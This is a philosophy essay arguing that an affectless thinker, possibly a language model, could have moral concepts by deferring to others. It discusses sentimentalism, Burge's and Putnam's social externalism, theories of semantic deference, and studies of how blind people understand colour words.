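# Possessing Moral Concepts by Deference, Without the Moral Feelings

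## What it is to have a moral concept, and what sentimentalists require

Moral concepts, such as wrongness and cruelty, are the concepts people use to judge actions, motives and characters. To have a concept, in the philosophical sense, is to be able to have thoughts that contain it, as the thought that lying is wrong contains the concept of wrongness. Almost every adult has that concept, but it is much less clear what having it requires. Sentimentalists, following David Hume and other eighteenth-century British philosophers, hold that it requires feeling. They think guilt, anger and disapproval are part of moral thinking itself, so someone who had never felt any of them would lack part of what it is to think that something is wrong.

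An idea from the philosophy of language and mind counts against the sentimentalists' requirement. People constantly think with concepts they only half understand. A driver can correctly believe that her alternator needs replacing without knowing what an alternator does. Her belief is about alternators because she means by the word what mechanics mean, and they know what an alternator does. In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge used cases of this kind to develop social externalism, the theory that what a person's concepts are about depends partly on what the words mean in her community. The driver has her concept by deference, meaning that she has it partly because her use of the word is held to the usage of people who understand it better.

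Deference and sentimentalism conflict over the affectless judge, a thinker who applies moral words but has none of the emotions that sentimentalists tie to them. Perhaps she has the concept of wrongness by relying on people who feel guilt and anger, as a driver can have the concept of an alternator by relying on mechanics. But the driver lacks information, which a mechanic could supply in five minutes, and nobody can give the judge the missing emotions that way. Some people with psychopathy or brain injuries may come close to being affectless judges. A language model, if it feels nothing, would fit the description more closely than any of them.

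### Content, cognitive significance and conception

An English cook moves to Chicago and buys zucchini for some weeks, thinking it is a local squash, before she realizes it is the courgette she has cooked all her life. Until then, she had two concepts with the same content, because the content of a concept is what it refers to and both referred to the same vegetable. The concepts differed in cognitive significance, which is the way a concept presents its object to the thinker. This is why she learned something from "courgettes are zucchini" that she could not have learned from "courgettes are courgettes."

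She also has a conception of courgettes, which is the body of beliefs she attaches to the concept. Hers is rich and includes when to salt them and which ones turn bitter. Her six-year-old's conception is that courgettes are green and should be avoided. They can still argue about courgettes because they are thinking about the same vegetable, and if she tells him that a courgette is botanically a fruit, he learns something about the vegetable he avoids.

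Deference works because a concept's content can stay the same even when a person's conception is thin or mistaken. If guilt and anger are only things most people associate with wrongness, a judge who lacks these feelings has an unusual conception of wrongness but still has the concept. A sentimentalist about concepts therefore has to show that the feelings are part of the concept, which requires a principled way to distinguish what is part of a concept from what people merely believe about its object.

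### Possession conditions: the case of "and"

Christopher Peacocke offered a theory of concepts in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). According to Ludwig's *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* (1994), the theory starts from the principle that a correct account of mastering a concept determines everything there is to that concept. To say what a concept is, one therefore describes what a thinker must do to grasp it fully. Peacocke calls this description a possession condition. His theory is a conceptual-role account, on which a concept's role in a thinker's inferences, perceptions, feelings and actions fixes which concept it is.

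His simplest example is "and". Suppose a thinker has some concept C that joins two thoughts into one. C is the concept of conjunction if she finds the following steps compelling, and finds them so because they have this form:

- from *p* and *q*, taken separately, to *p* C *q*
- from *p* C *q* to *p*
- from *p* C *q* to *q*

The first step ends in a thought containing the concept, and the other two start from one. Peacocke adds that the thinker must find the steps *primitively* compelling. This means that she finds them compelling without having inferred them from other premises or principles, and that she can have the concept without treating their correctness as answerable to anything further. A student who accepts the steps only because her logic teacher vouches for them does not meet this condition. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to have a concept by deference, since deferring is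 roughly relying on another person's vouching.

According to Peacocke, a habit of inference fixes what "and" refers to because "and" stands for whatever function makes those inferences preserve truth. Only one function does. The inference from *p* and *q* to *p* C *q* preserves truth only if *p* C *q* is true when both parts are true. The inferences from *p* C *q* to *p* and to *q* preserve truth only if *p* C *q* is false in the other three cases, where at least one part is false. That settles every line of the truth table. Both directions are needed, because the first inference alone would allow eight functions, including "or", and the other two alone would allow both "and" and a useless connective that makes every compound false.

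As Ludwig points out, "and" is about the most favourable case there is, because its truth table exhausts its meaning. Peacocke's condition for "red" appeals not to such inferences but to what a thinker is disposed to believe about the things she sees. Ludwig also asks how many concepts have a possession condition that does not already presuppose the concept in question. "Wrong" seems to be a hard case because it has no truth table and because the obvious proposal, that one has the concept if one tends to judge things wrong when they are wrong, is circular. A sentimentalist can propose that feeling does for "wrong" what visual experience does for "red", so that the fully competent thinker moves from guilt or anger to the judgment that something is wrong, and from that judgment to a readiness to feel guilt or anger.

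Peacocke's conditions describe full grasp of a concept. If thinking with a concept required full grasp, the driver would have no thoughts about alternators. Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, argues that most leading theories of content have this implication because they share what he calls the achievement view, on which having a thought involving a concept is exercising an ability associated with that concept. Most defenders of these theories then make an exception for people who defer. Greenberg prefers a responsibility view, on which a thought involves a concept when the thinker is subject to the standard associated with it, whether or not she can meet that standard. He also argues that people can think with concepts that nobody fully grasps, so deference to a master is not necessary.

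The two views require different things of the affectless judge. On the achievement view she needs the exemption, so somebody else must have the feelings and she must stand in the right relation to that person. On the responsibility view it could be enough that her use of "wrong" is open to correction by a standard that involves the feelings. This condition is easier to satisfy, but it raises the question of what distinguishes a thinker who is subject to a standard she cannot meet from one to whom the standard does not apply.

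### Three claims about emotion

"Sentimentalism" is a family of views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) separates claims about what explains moral judgments, what they consist in, what makes them true and how people come to know them, and treats these claims as logically independent. Only the first two kinds of claim matter for having a moral concept, and the second includes two quite different proposals.

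The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that moral judgments are mostly quick emotional reactions, which people then defend with reasoning. In his best-known study, people condemned harmless incest between siblings and then struggled to say why. The philosopher Joshua May has replied that the experimental effects are small. Making people smell something foul, for example, barely changes their moral verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that sentimentalists can accept this, since their better evidence is the match between what people condemn and what independently makes them angry or upset. Even if Haidt is right, a cause of a judgment need not be part of it. Hunger makes people notice restaurants, but the concept of a restaurant doesn't include hunger. Someone who made moral judgments without feeling would therefore be an exception to Haidt's generalisation, which allows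 for exceptions.

Jesse Prinz makes a much stronger claim, that emotions are constituents of moral judgments. In *Empirical resolutions to metaethical debates*, he defines a moral value as a sentiment, by which he means a standing disposition to feel emotions such as guilt and shame towards oneself and anger and disgust towards others. When the disposition becomes active, it produces an emotion, and that emotion *is* the judgment. If I remember hurting someone and feel guilty, my guilt about it is my judgment that it was wrong. Prinz writes that emotions "function like predicates in thought", meaning that the feeling has the role in the judgment that the word "wrong" has in a sentence.

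As part of his evidence, Prinz told twenty participants about an affectless judge named Frank, a student who insists that his fraternity brothers do wrong when they smoke marijuana. Frank feels no anger or disgust when he sees them smoke, and no shame when he one day smokes some himself. When asked what Frank really thinks, 89.5% chose the answer that he finds smoking acceptable, whatever he says. Prinz acknowledges that people may treat emotion as evidence of a moral view even if it isn't essential to one, and that they may be mistaken about what moral judgments are. Respondents could also have been reacting to Frank's hypocrisy rather than to his missing feelings, so a version in which he feels nothing but abstains would be better evidence.

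Prinz relies more heavily on experiments in which induced emotion changes verdicts. He and two colleagues gave people a bitter drink and found that their moral judgments became more severe. That result fits Haidt's claim about causes just as well. Prinz argues for the stronger claim by inference to the best explanation from many such findings. He also challenges his opponents to say what thought a person is expressing if she can judge without passion that killing the innocent is bad. He doubts that they have a good answer, and adds that if dispassionate moral judgments did turn up, they might be a different kind of thought expressed in the same words as ordinary ones. This addition protects the theory, but its drawback is that it lets a sentimentalist reclassify any counterexample. Deference offers at least a possible answer to the challenge, which is that she is expressing the same thought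 that other people express with those words. She can do so because she means by them what other people mean.

On the remaining proposal, to judge something wrong is to judge that a certain emotion would be *fitting*. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson (2000) proposed, as a general formula, that to think a thing has some evaluative property is to think it appropriate to feel a certain emotion in response to it. For example, to think a joke funny is to think that it merits amusement, whether or not one laughs. Sedgwick (2008) quotes this formula in *Sentimentalism and Moral Motivation* and applies it to morality. Allan Gibbard's moral version, as Nye (2022) words it in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, is that to judge an act blameworthy is to judge it fitting for the agent to feel guilty and for others to be angry at her.

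Even philosophers who accept the idea disagree about the details. Gibbard himself distinguished "wrong" from "blameworthy". Someone who lashes out in grief at a friend offering condolences may act wrongly without being blameworthy, because her grief excuses her. Sedgwick handles such cases by saying that to think an act wrong is to think guilt appropriate before considering the agent's circumstances. Nye ties wrongness to a different emotion, a forward-looking feeling of obligation like that of someone who sees a person in trouble and feels that she "just can't" leave.

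D'Arms and Jacobson do not accept this view for wrongness, although they are usually associated with it. In a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism*, Olson (2023) reports that they apply the view to the funny, the shameful and the disgusting, but deny that being wrong is the same as meriting guilt. Their example is Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter for the success of his fleet. Even if he did what he morally ought to have done, guilt would be fitting because he betrayed her. Olson is not persuaded, and suggests that the killing was wrong in one respect and merited guilt in that same respect. *The alchemists* (2025) raises the more general worry that D'Arms and Jacobson try to ground values in facts about human sentiments while also treating facts about those same values as fundamental.

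This view may leave room for the affectless judge, because a judgment about an emotion is not an instance of that emotion. A man in a deep depression can think that joy is the fitting response to his daughter's wedding and feel none. People can also have the feeling without the judgment. Nye describes someone who feels guilty about breaking a friend's lamp even though he took every care and judges that he did nothing blameworthy. If feeling and judgment can occur separately in these ways, a person could in principle make the judgment without ever having the feeling. If she existed and really made moral judgments, she would refute Prinz's claim but not necessarily this one.

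Prinz counts the gap between feeling and judgment against the view. He argues that if moral judgments were thoughts about emotions, people who are poor at thinking about mental states should lose the ability to make them, and they do not. The view also leaves less room for an affectless judge than it seems to. She needs the concept of guilt, which someone who has never felt guilt may have only by deference. She also needs to grasp fittingness, which Olson finds obscure even in D'Arms and Jacobson's full-length treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* explains that, on Gibbard's account, to think guilt fitting is to accept norms that permit it, and accepting a norm is a motivational tendency to act or feel in ways one would avow in discussion. A thinker with no such tendency would not count as making the judgment. The version of the view that allows for her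 is the one on which a person can simply have beliefs about fittingness.

### Judgment and motivation

An affectless judge may lack motivation as well as feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) defines motivational internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. The motivation can be slight. Contemporary internalists allow that stronger desires can outweigh it, and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it altogether. Externalists hold that moral judgment motivates people only in combination with some further desire, which a person might lack.

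One of the main arguments for sentimentalism starts from internalism, the view that moral judgments motivate by their nature. If that is true, and if beliefs alone never motivate, as Hume held and many still think, then moral judgments must consist at least partly of something other than belief. But a motive is not a feeling. Someone might reliably keep her promises because she judges it right, while feeling neither guilt nor warmth about it. She would have the motivation that internalism requires but still lack what Prinz requires.

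Internalists usually say that a person who calls an act wrong and is wholly unmoved either lacks competence with the word or is using it in inverted commas, to mean only what other people call wrong. A criminal might use it this way when professing remorse in the hope of a shorter sentence. The same suspicion applies to any attempt to have moral concepts by deference. The driver, however, relies on mechanics for what "alternator" means and still believes that her alternator is failing, not merely that what mechanics call an alternator is failing. If the affectless judge can defer in the same way about "wrong", she is not using the word in inverted commas.

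### Deferring about a word and deferring about a verdict

Relying on others for the meaning of a word is different from relying on them for its application. A patient who asks what "benign" means needs help with the meaning, while one who knows the meaning and asks whether her tumour is benign needs help applying the word. Similarly, someone who means by "wrong" whatever competent speakers mean by it relies on them for the meaning, while someone who accepts that eating meat is wrong because a friend she admires told her so relies on the friend for the application.

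A person who fully understands "wrong" may still take someone's word that an act is wrong, and a person who relies on others for the meaning of "wrong" may argue with them about every verdict. So although many philosophers find something amiss in taking moral verdicts second-hand, objections to doing so do not automatically apply to having a moral concept second-hand.

Deference about meaning is harder to picture in morality, though. Pathologists largely agree on which tumours are benign, but people who share the concept of wrongness disagree widely about what falls under it. Nye's examples of what people have coherently thought wrong include harming others and failing to help them, but also sexual practices, swearing, breaches of etiquette and the neglect of religious observances. A newcomer could not, then, defer to an agreed list of wrong acts. If Nye is right, what those speakers have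 in common is a link to moral emotions, which an affectless judge cannot supply for herself.

### The argument

Put together, these materials yield an argument that a machine could have moral concepts.

1. A thinker can use a concept that she grasps only in part, if she stands in a suitable relation to people who grasp it fully.
2. This holds even when what she lacks is a response and not a piece of information.
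3. It holds for moral concepts.
4. A machine can stand in that relation.

So a machine without moral feelings could have moral concepts.

The argument grants much of what the sentimentalist claims. Someone who thinks feelings have nothing to do with moral concepts doesn't need the argument, since on that view a thinker without feelings might grasp "wrong" as fully as anyone. The conclusion is also modest, because it concerns only partial grasp, and a machine could have the concept of wrongness and still apply it badly.

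Premise 1 rests on Burge's example of a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Premise 2 is less familiar. People who have never seen colour use colour words, so they test whether deference can make up for a missing experience. People who call things disgusting without ever feeling disgust are closer to the moral case, because the response they lack is an emotion. Whether deference can make up for missing moral feelings depends largely on the kind of sentimentalism. If the feelings are a condition on mastering "wrong", as in a possession condition of Peacocke's kind, a thinker without them may fall short of mastery and defer to others for the rest. If Prinz is right that the emotion is itself the predicate in the thought, it is hard to see how deference could replace it.

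Most of the cases bear on premise 3, because even someone who accepts deference about diseases, colours and the disgusting may think morality is an exception. Judges who are unmoved by their own moral verdicts test internalism. The closest human examples of judges without moral feelings are psychopaths and patients who lost those feelings through brain injury. Outsiders who apply a community's words for cruelty or courage without sharing its values bear on whether someone can follow an evaluative practice without taking part in it. Two communities that use "good" to guide action but apply it to different things raise the question of who sets the word's meaning, and so whom a newcomer would be deferring to. Accepting a moral verdict on someone else's word also bears on premise 3, because it helps check whether the problem people find with second-hand morality lies in the concept or only in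 the verdict.

Premise 4 depends on the answers to two questions about language models. The first is whether the human use of "wrong" sets any standard for a model's use of the word, or whether the model only reproduces human patterns of use. The second is how much of the concept models grasp on their own, since deference has to supply the rest.

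## The patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh

A man has had arthritis for years. He knows that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that arthritis is better to have than liver cancer. Then his thigh begins to ache, and he tells his doctor he is afraid the arthritis has spread there. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, a definition found in any dictionary. The man is surprised, but he gives up the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

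Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, based the best-known argument for social externalism on this patient, whom later writers call Bert. The argument begins by simply describing his case in the ordinary way. Before the appointment, Bert believed that he had arthritis in his thigh. His belief was false, but it was about arthritis, even though he misunderstood what arthritis is.

In the second step, Burge changes the community but keeps Bert's body and physical history the same from birth until he speaks to the doctor. Bert feels the same aches and hears the same words. But the doctors, dictionary-makers and informed laypeople around him apply "arthritis" to a wider range of rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. When he tells his doctor, in the same words, that he has arthritis in his thigh, he is right.

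In the third step, Burge claims that this other Bert has no thoughts about arthritis at all. The word he picked up doesn't mean arthritis in his community, he has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how else he could have acquired the notion. Instead, he has a concept of the wider range of ailments, which philosophers sometimes call "tharthritis". So the two men are physically identical and everything feels the same to them, but they have different beliefs, one false and the other true, entirely because the people around them use a word differently.

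Bert's belief was already about arthritis before the doctor corrected him. Burge remarks that it would have been even if Bert had dropped dead as soon as he voiced his fear. Both Berts are equally willing to accept correction, so what each man is thinking about depends not only on that willingness but also on the people who would correct him.

Bert's reaction to the doctor is good evidence for Burge's description. If Bert had meant some wider ailment by "arthritis", his belief would have been true. The doctor would only have been telling him that other people use the word differently, which would have given him no reason to change his mind about his thigh. Sawyer (2003) points out in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* that this argument is not a proof. An opponent can consistently say that Bert's beliefs were never about arthritis, but she must then reinterpret much of what people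 ordinarily say they believe.

Åsa Maria Wikforss tried to resist Burge's argument without accepting that consequence. She argued that experts' definitions can be wrong, so perhaps arthritis really can occur outside the joints. The second community might even be ours in the future, after some medical discoveries. In that case both Berts have the same concept, and the two communities have different theories of one disease. Sawyer replies that Wikforss confuses what Bert's neighbours can know with what is true in the story. They may be unable to rule out that their definition is wrong, but Burge stipulates that it is right. That seems a fair defence of Burge. Still, Wikforss is right that experts can be wrong about the thing they define, and Burge later built a different thought experiment on that possibility.

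### Elms and sofas

Hilary Putnam had already admitted, in 1975, that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He had the same conception of both, roughly that of a big deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, and if he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong. Putnam explained this by the division of linguistic labour, in which a few people can tell elms from beeches and everyone else relies on them when using the words. Unlike Bert, who has a false belief about what arthritis is, Putnam had hardly any beliefs about elms, so his example suggests that a person can refer to a thing while knowing almost nothing that distinguishes it from other things. But his argument was about what words refer to, mainly words for natural kinds such as elms and gold. Burge extended the point to what people think, and to a much larger range of words.

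In a later thought experiment, from 1986, Burge imagines a man who knows exactly what everyone says about sofas and can pick them out reliably. The man comes to suspect that everyone is mistaken and that sofas are really works of art or religious artefacts, and he proposes reasonable tests of this theory. His physical double lives in a place where the things that look like sofas really are works of art or religious artefacts, and most would collapse if anyone sat on them. People there know this, although the double wrongly supposes that they take the objects for furniture. The double's theory is about these objects, not sofas, and it is true, unlike the first man's.

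The sofa theorist knows everything a dictionary could tell him about the word "sofa", but he is mistaken about sofas themselves. Sawyer concludes from this that social externalism doesn't depend on incomplete understanding, because even a fully competent speaker's thoughts can vary with her surroundings. Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, adds that the nature of the things themselves, rather than expert opinion, determines how anyone ought to apply a concept. Consulting an expert helps only if the expert knows about those things. Someone who relies on a botanist for "elm" therefore relies on her to be right about elms. Similarly, someone who relied on others for "wrong" would need them to be right about wrongness, whoever the moral experts may be.

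The sofa theorist doesn't defer, either. He knows what other people believe about sofas and thinks they are wrong. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, collects further cases in which people seem to think with half-understood concepts without deferring to anyone. Newton had many correct thoughts about the limits of particular series, although his attempts to explain what a limit is were confused and nobody else in his day could have corrected him. Judges arguably reasoned about opportunity costs long before they knew any economic theory. Greenberg concludes that deference is "a red herring". De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, argue instead that externalism and deference are closely related. Either way, deference could still be one way of thinking with a concept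 one only half understands, and the one that would matter for someone who relies on other people's feelings.

### How a word carries its content from one person to another

Burge and Putnam both appeal to people's willingness to accept correction from those who know better. Greenberg finds no standard account of what that willingness amounts to. On the weakest version, Bert only has to belong to the community and not keep his own usage despite clear evidence that the experts use the word differently. A stronger version requires him to intend to mean by "arthritis" whatever the experts mean. A third requires a tendency to bring his use of the word into line with the doctors' if he notices that the two diverge. Greenberg thinks ordinary cases support nothing more demanding than this tendency. If deferring to experts meant acquiring their abilities, most people who talk about viruses, modems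 or minor chords would not count as deferring.

Some philosophers build deference into the deferrer's own rule for what a word refers to. Putnam's rule for "elm" would then be something like "whatever the tree experts count as an elm." Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference Versus Semantic Coordination*, argue that this prevents novices and experts from sharing a concept. A botanist doesn't identify elms by asking what botanists would say. Her rule and Putnam's pick out the same trees only because of who the experts happen to be and what they happen to think. Two novices would also have different concepts if they would trust different people in even one imaginable situation. An affectless judge with such a rule for "wrong" could refer to wrongness but wouldn't have the concept that other people have, just as the cook in Chicago had different concepts of zucchini and courgettes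 even though their content was the same.

The Schroeters' own account starts from how things seem to the person who hears the word. When the doctor tells Bert that arthritis is a disease of the joints, it seems obvious to Bert that they are discussing the same thing, and he needs no evidence for it. The cook, by contrast, could sensibly have doubted that courgettes are zucchini. Schroeter and Schroeter propose that links like the one between Bert and his doctor join the thoughts of many people, past and present, into a single tradition, and that reference normally belongs to the tradition as a whole. On this view, Bert thinks about arthritis because his thoughts belong to a tradition that is about arthritis.

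To take part in the tradition, Bert must be disposed to treat what other people say about "arthritis" as bearing directly on his own beliefs. For example, he must see at once that he and the doctor are contradicting each other. He doesn't have to regard the doctor as an authority. He could reply that doctors know nothing about arthritis, and they would still be disagreeing about it. This makes it easy to explain how the sofa theorist can disagree with everyone else about sofas.

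But the impression of a shared topic can be false. In Gareth Evans's example, the name "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island through a misunderstanding. This could have happened without any speaker noticing a change of subject. Schroeter and Schroeter therefore treat sameness of reference as a default that such facts can defeat. They acknowledge that they still need to specify the linking relation and the cases in which the default fails.

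Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan, whose theories otherwise differ, both explain how people share concepts in terms of tracking. On their view, a concept is about the thing it tracks, and other people's reports are one way to track it. Greenberg quotes Fodor's remark that linguistic deference is "the use of experts as instruments". A person who can't recognise elms can ask a botanist, much as a person who can't judge a fever by touch can use a thermometer. The person must be disposed to apply the concept when reliable informants say the thing is present, and to withhold it when they say it is absent.

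Greenberg doubts that actual deferrers are so well connected to what they are thinking about. Suppose a man can't recognise jazz but would accept correction from a friend who can. Often she isn't there, and when she is, she may say nothing or be tired and get it wrong. He also often classifies music silently, so she can't correct him. At best his concept tracks her corrections, including the mistaken ones. Bert's case shows the difficulty, because he applied "arthritis" to his thigh before he asked anyone. If what he tracked determined what he was thinking about, his concept would seem to cover thigh ailments too, and his belief would have been true.

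The tracking account fits Bert less well than it fits people who ask others before they judge. Putnam, for example, might have asked whether a particular tree was an elm, but he would have been asking for a verdict on the tree, not for the meaning of "elm". Bert relied on other people for the meaning of "arthritis" but reached his mistaken verdict by himself, so the accounts based on correction and on a shared topic fit him better.

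### Peacocke's concession

Bert doesn't satisfy Christopher Peacocke's requirement for full grasp, since he misunderstands what arthritis is. Peacocke accepted that people like Bert can nevertheless have thoughts containing the concept, and he offered a separate set of conditions for them. Greenberg reports the conditions for the concept *red*, which Peacocke takes to be sufficient together:

- The person is willing to assert sincerely some sentence containing the word "red", or a translation of it.
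- She has some minimal knowledge of the kind of thing the word refers to, for instance that it is a colour word.
- She defers, in her use of the word, to members of her linguistic community.

These conditions are much easier to meet than a possession condition. Greenberg objects that they are also unconnected to the rest of Peacocke's theory. A person who defers, like the student who trusts her logic teacher, doesn't find the required steps primitively compelling. So deferring has to be a second way of having a concept, and Peacocke doesn't explain what the two ways have in common. We understand why building a house and buying one can both make a person its owner only because we know what owning is.

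Greenberg (2014), in *Troubles for Content II*, makes the complaint more general by comparing thought with regicide. We can explain why whether a killing is a regicide depends on social facts, because regicide is the killing of a king and being a king depends on one's relations to other people. Burge's cases give us reason to think that what Bert believes also depends on social facts. But to explain why, we would need an account of what it is for a thought to have content, and adding a clause about deference to an existing theory doesn't provide one. Adding the clause also makes it harder to justify refusing another for people like Newton, who had nobody to defer to.

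Greenberg's own answer is the responsibility view, on which deferring is one way to become answerable to the same standard as the expert. Peacocke could instead insist that his three conditions are sufficient and leave it to others to explain why. That would be enough for Bert, since hardly anyone doubts that he has thoughts about arthritis. It is less satisfactory for an affectless judge, because it is hard to tell whether deference could give her moral concepts without knowing why it gives Bert the concept of arthritis.

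### Is the patient thinking only about a word?

A sceptic can accept the story about Bert but deny that he thinks about arthritis. On the metalinguistic reading, Bert believed only that his thigh had whatever disease people call "arthritis". His double had the same belief but lived in a community that used the word differently. Their beliefs would then differ in truth just as "it is raining here" can be true in Glasgow and false in Cairo, and Burge's conclusion that they have different concepts would not follow.

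Bert probably believes that people call his disease "arthritis". But suppose he asks himself whether he would still have arthritis if nobody had ever named it. The answer is obviously yes. If "arthritis" in his thoughts simply meant "whatever people call 'arthritis'", the answer would be no, since nobody would then call anything "arthritis".

The sceptic can repair her proposal by making the description refer to what people *actually* call "arthritis", whatever they might have called it in other circumstances. This avoids the objection, but most people would define many of their own words badly, so she still has to reinterpret their beliefs as well as Bert's. Sawyer notes that such reinterpretations also make psychological generalisations less general. We would ordinarily say that people who think they have arthritis tend to avoid opening jars, and we would include both Bert and rheumatologists.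 On the metalinguistic reading, Bert and the rheumatologists have different beliefs about themselves, so a single generalisation no longer covers them.

The reading is right that Bert depends on the word to think about the disease. But how a person comes to think about something need not be part of what she thinks. Someone who knows of Napoleon only from books is thinking about Napoleon, not about whoever the books call "Napoleon".

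### How little understanding is enough?

Jessica Brown and Sanford Goldberg have argued that a person's understanding can be so thin, or so eccentric, that she no longer shares the concept. This is hard to deny altogether. A woman might overhear the word "arthritis" in a waiting room and take it for the name of a Greek island. If she then says she would love to spend a fortnight in Arthritis, nobody would report her as having a desire about the disease, however willing she is to accept correction.

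Defenders of deference mostly agree that there is some minimum requirement for having a concept. Peacocke requires a person to know roughly what kind of thing the word refers to, which the woman in the waiting room doesn't. Schroeter and Schroeter allow people to reject almost any particular belief about arthritis, but not all of them at once. Greenberg suggests that even being subject to a standard may require some tendency to follow it. A chess player who breaks the rules can still be subject to them, but someone who moves the pieces at random may not be playing chess. Sawyer holds that people grasp a concept to different degrees, and grasp it better as they learn more about the things it applies to, which makes a sharp boundary unlikely.

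Bert is far above any plausible minimum, and Putnam, who knew that an elm is a tree, was probably above it too, so Brown and Goldberg's point is no objection to Burge's use of the case. It is a bigger problem for moral concepts, because the minimum for "wrong" is unclear. If knowing that the word criticises actions is enough, an affectless judge could meet the minimum. A sentimentalist might reply that she also needs some acquaintance with guilt or anger, and that without it she would be like the woman with the Greek island. The arthritis case can't settle this, since nobody thinks a particular feeling is part of understanding what arthritis is.

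Bert lacked information, and the doctor gave it to him in a sentence. Putnam could have learned to recognise elms from a botanist, and the sofa theorist could have carried out his tests. Greenberg observes that an expert can help a novice connect a word with the world because both can look at the same thing, but it is harder to see how she could help him make the right connections among his own mental states. Sentimentalists who think that mastery of "wrong" includes a readiness to move from judgment to guilt or anger require a connection of this harder kind. Burge's example therefore gives good support to the claim that people can think with concepts they only partly grasp, but it doesn't settle whether they can do so when the missing part is a response. Peacocke's conditions would allow this in at least one case, since a person can meet all three for "red" without ever having seen the colour.

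## Colour words used by people who have never seen colour

A woman blind from birth can meet all three of Peacocke's conditions for having the concept *red* by deference. But she lacks the experience of seeing red, and nobody can supply it by telling her something, as the doctor did when he told Bert the fact he was missing about arthritis. If she still has thoughts about red, deference can make up for a missing experience as well as missing information.

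*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* repeats John Locke's 1690 story of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. The man may only have meant it as a comparison. But if blind people generally understood colour words no better than that, they might be in the position of the woman who thought arthritis was a Greek island, and their willingness to accept correction would matter little to whether they have colour concepts. Psychologists have since learned a good deal about how much blind people do understand.

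### What blind people know about colour

In the 1970s Shepard and Cooper asked six adults blind from birth how similar various colours were, and their answers revealed little more than a division between warm colours and cool ones. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, tested 48 students. Sixteen had been totally blind since infancy, sixteen had lost their sight later, typically in their teens, and sixteen could see. Each student ranked all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity, and a statistical program turned each group's rankings into a map on which similar colours lie close together. All three maps were colour wheels, running from red through yellow, green and blue to violet and back to red. The only difference in the map for the students blind from infancy was that gold and yellow were swapped, as were purple and violet.

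The colour wheel fits the rankings of some blind students much better than others. It accounted for more than half of the variation in the rankings of every sighted student, but of only seven of the sixteen students who had never seen. The lowest figure was 8% among the blind students and 66% among the sighted. Marmor's result is therefore strong evidence of what a person can learn about colour without seeing it, but weaker evidence of what blind people in general know.

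The students said they had picked up what they knew about colour from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress. Most of those blind from infancy had not thought of the rainbow or the colour wheel while ranking, and those who had did no better. Marmor points out that ordinary English contains much of the information. People talk of a bluish green but not a bluish yellow, so a careful listener can work out that blue is next to green but not yellow.

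Kim, Aheimer, Montané Manrara and Bedny (2021) asked whether blind people also understand why things have the colours they do. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes their three experiments, which compared 20 adults blind from birth with 19 sighted adults. The groups differed most when they named the common colours of objects. Nearly all the sighted participants said bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did.

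Blind and sighted participants differed much less when judging whether two objects of the same kind would be the same colour. Both groups expected two strawberries to match, and two stop signs, but not two books. To rule out memory, the experimenters then described objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem that the islanders use for power, and both groups' judgments followed the same pattern. With real objects, blind participants had distinguished natural things from things like books somewhat less sharply than sighted participants, but this difference disappeared with the invented objects.

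Their explanations were similar too. When the experimenters asked why natural things have their colours, about a third of each group answered that they just do, and about as many described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter cited visibility.

The banana mistake is less damaging than it looks, because someone who doesn't know that bananas are yellow is ignorant about bananas but may understand yellow perfectly well. A sighted person who had never come across a banana would make the same mistake. Other studies suggest that the gaps vary with the task. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in a 2007 study by Connolly and colleagues named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when sorting them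 into groups.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours a thing is likely to have, a question hardly anyone answers out loud. The 60 manufactured objects in the study included a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted participant's. In both groups, the estimates closely followed how much colour helps an object do its job. One sighted participant explained that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant reasoned that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

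The experimenters also tried a text-only version of GPT-4, whose estimates correlated at 0.5 with those of each group. Its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. Blind people don't generally talk about colour like that. Even a blind four-year-old girl whom Landau and Gleitman studied in the 1980s knew that people can perceive colour only with their eyes.

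Blind and sighted people can give similar answers about colour through different processes. Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau (2026), in *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, review work showing that sighted people draw on visual parts of the brain when they judge colours, even where blind people answer just as quickly. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* discusses a brain-imaging experiment in which similarities between colour words showed up in the visual cortex of sighted people and in language-related regions of blind people. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life also think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

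Toro-Hernández and his co-authors also report a new result. When sighted people listed the properties of things, their lists were less predictable for abstract things such as jealousy than for concrete things such as carrots, but blind people's lists showed no such gap. This would fit the idea that blind people learn about carrots largely from talk, much as everyone learns about jealousy. But the measure is hard to trust. It counts a step in a list as large if it is at least as large as that list's median step, so about half the steps in any list count as large, and the score depends almost entirely on the number of steps.

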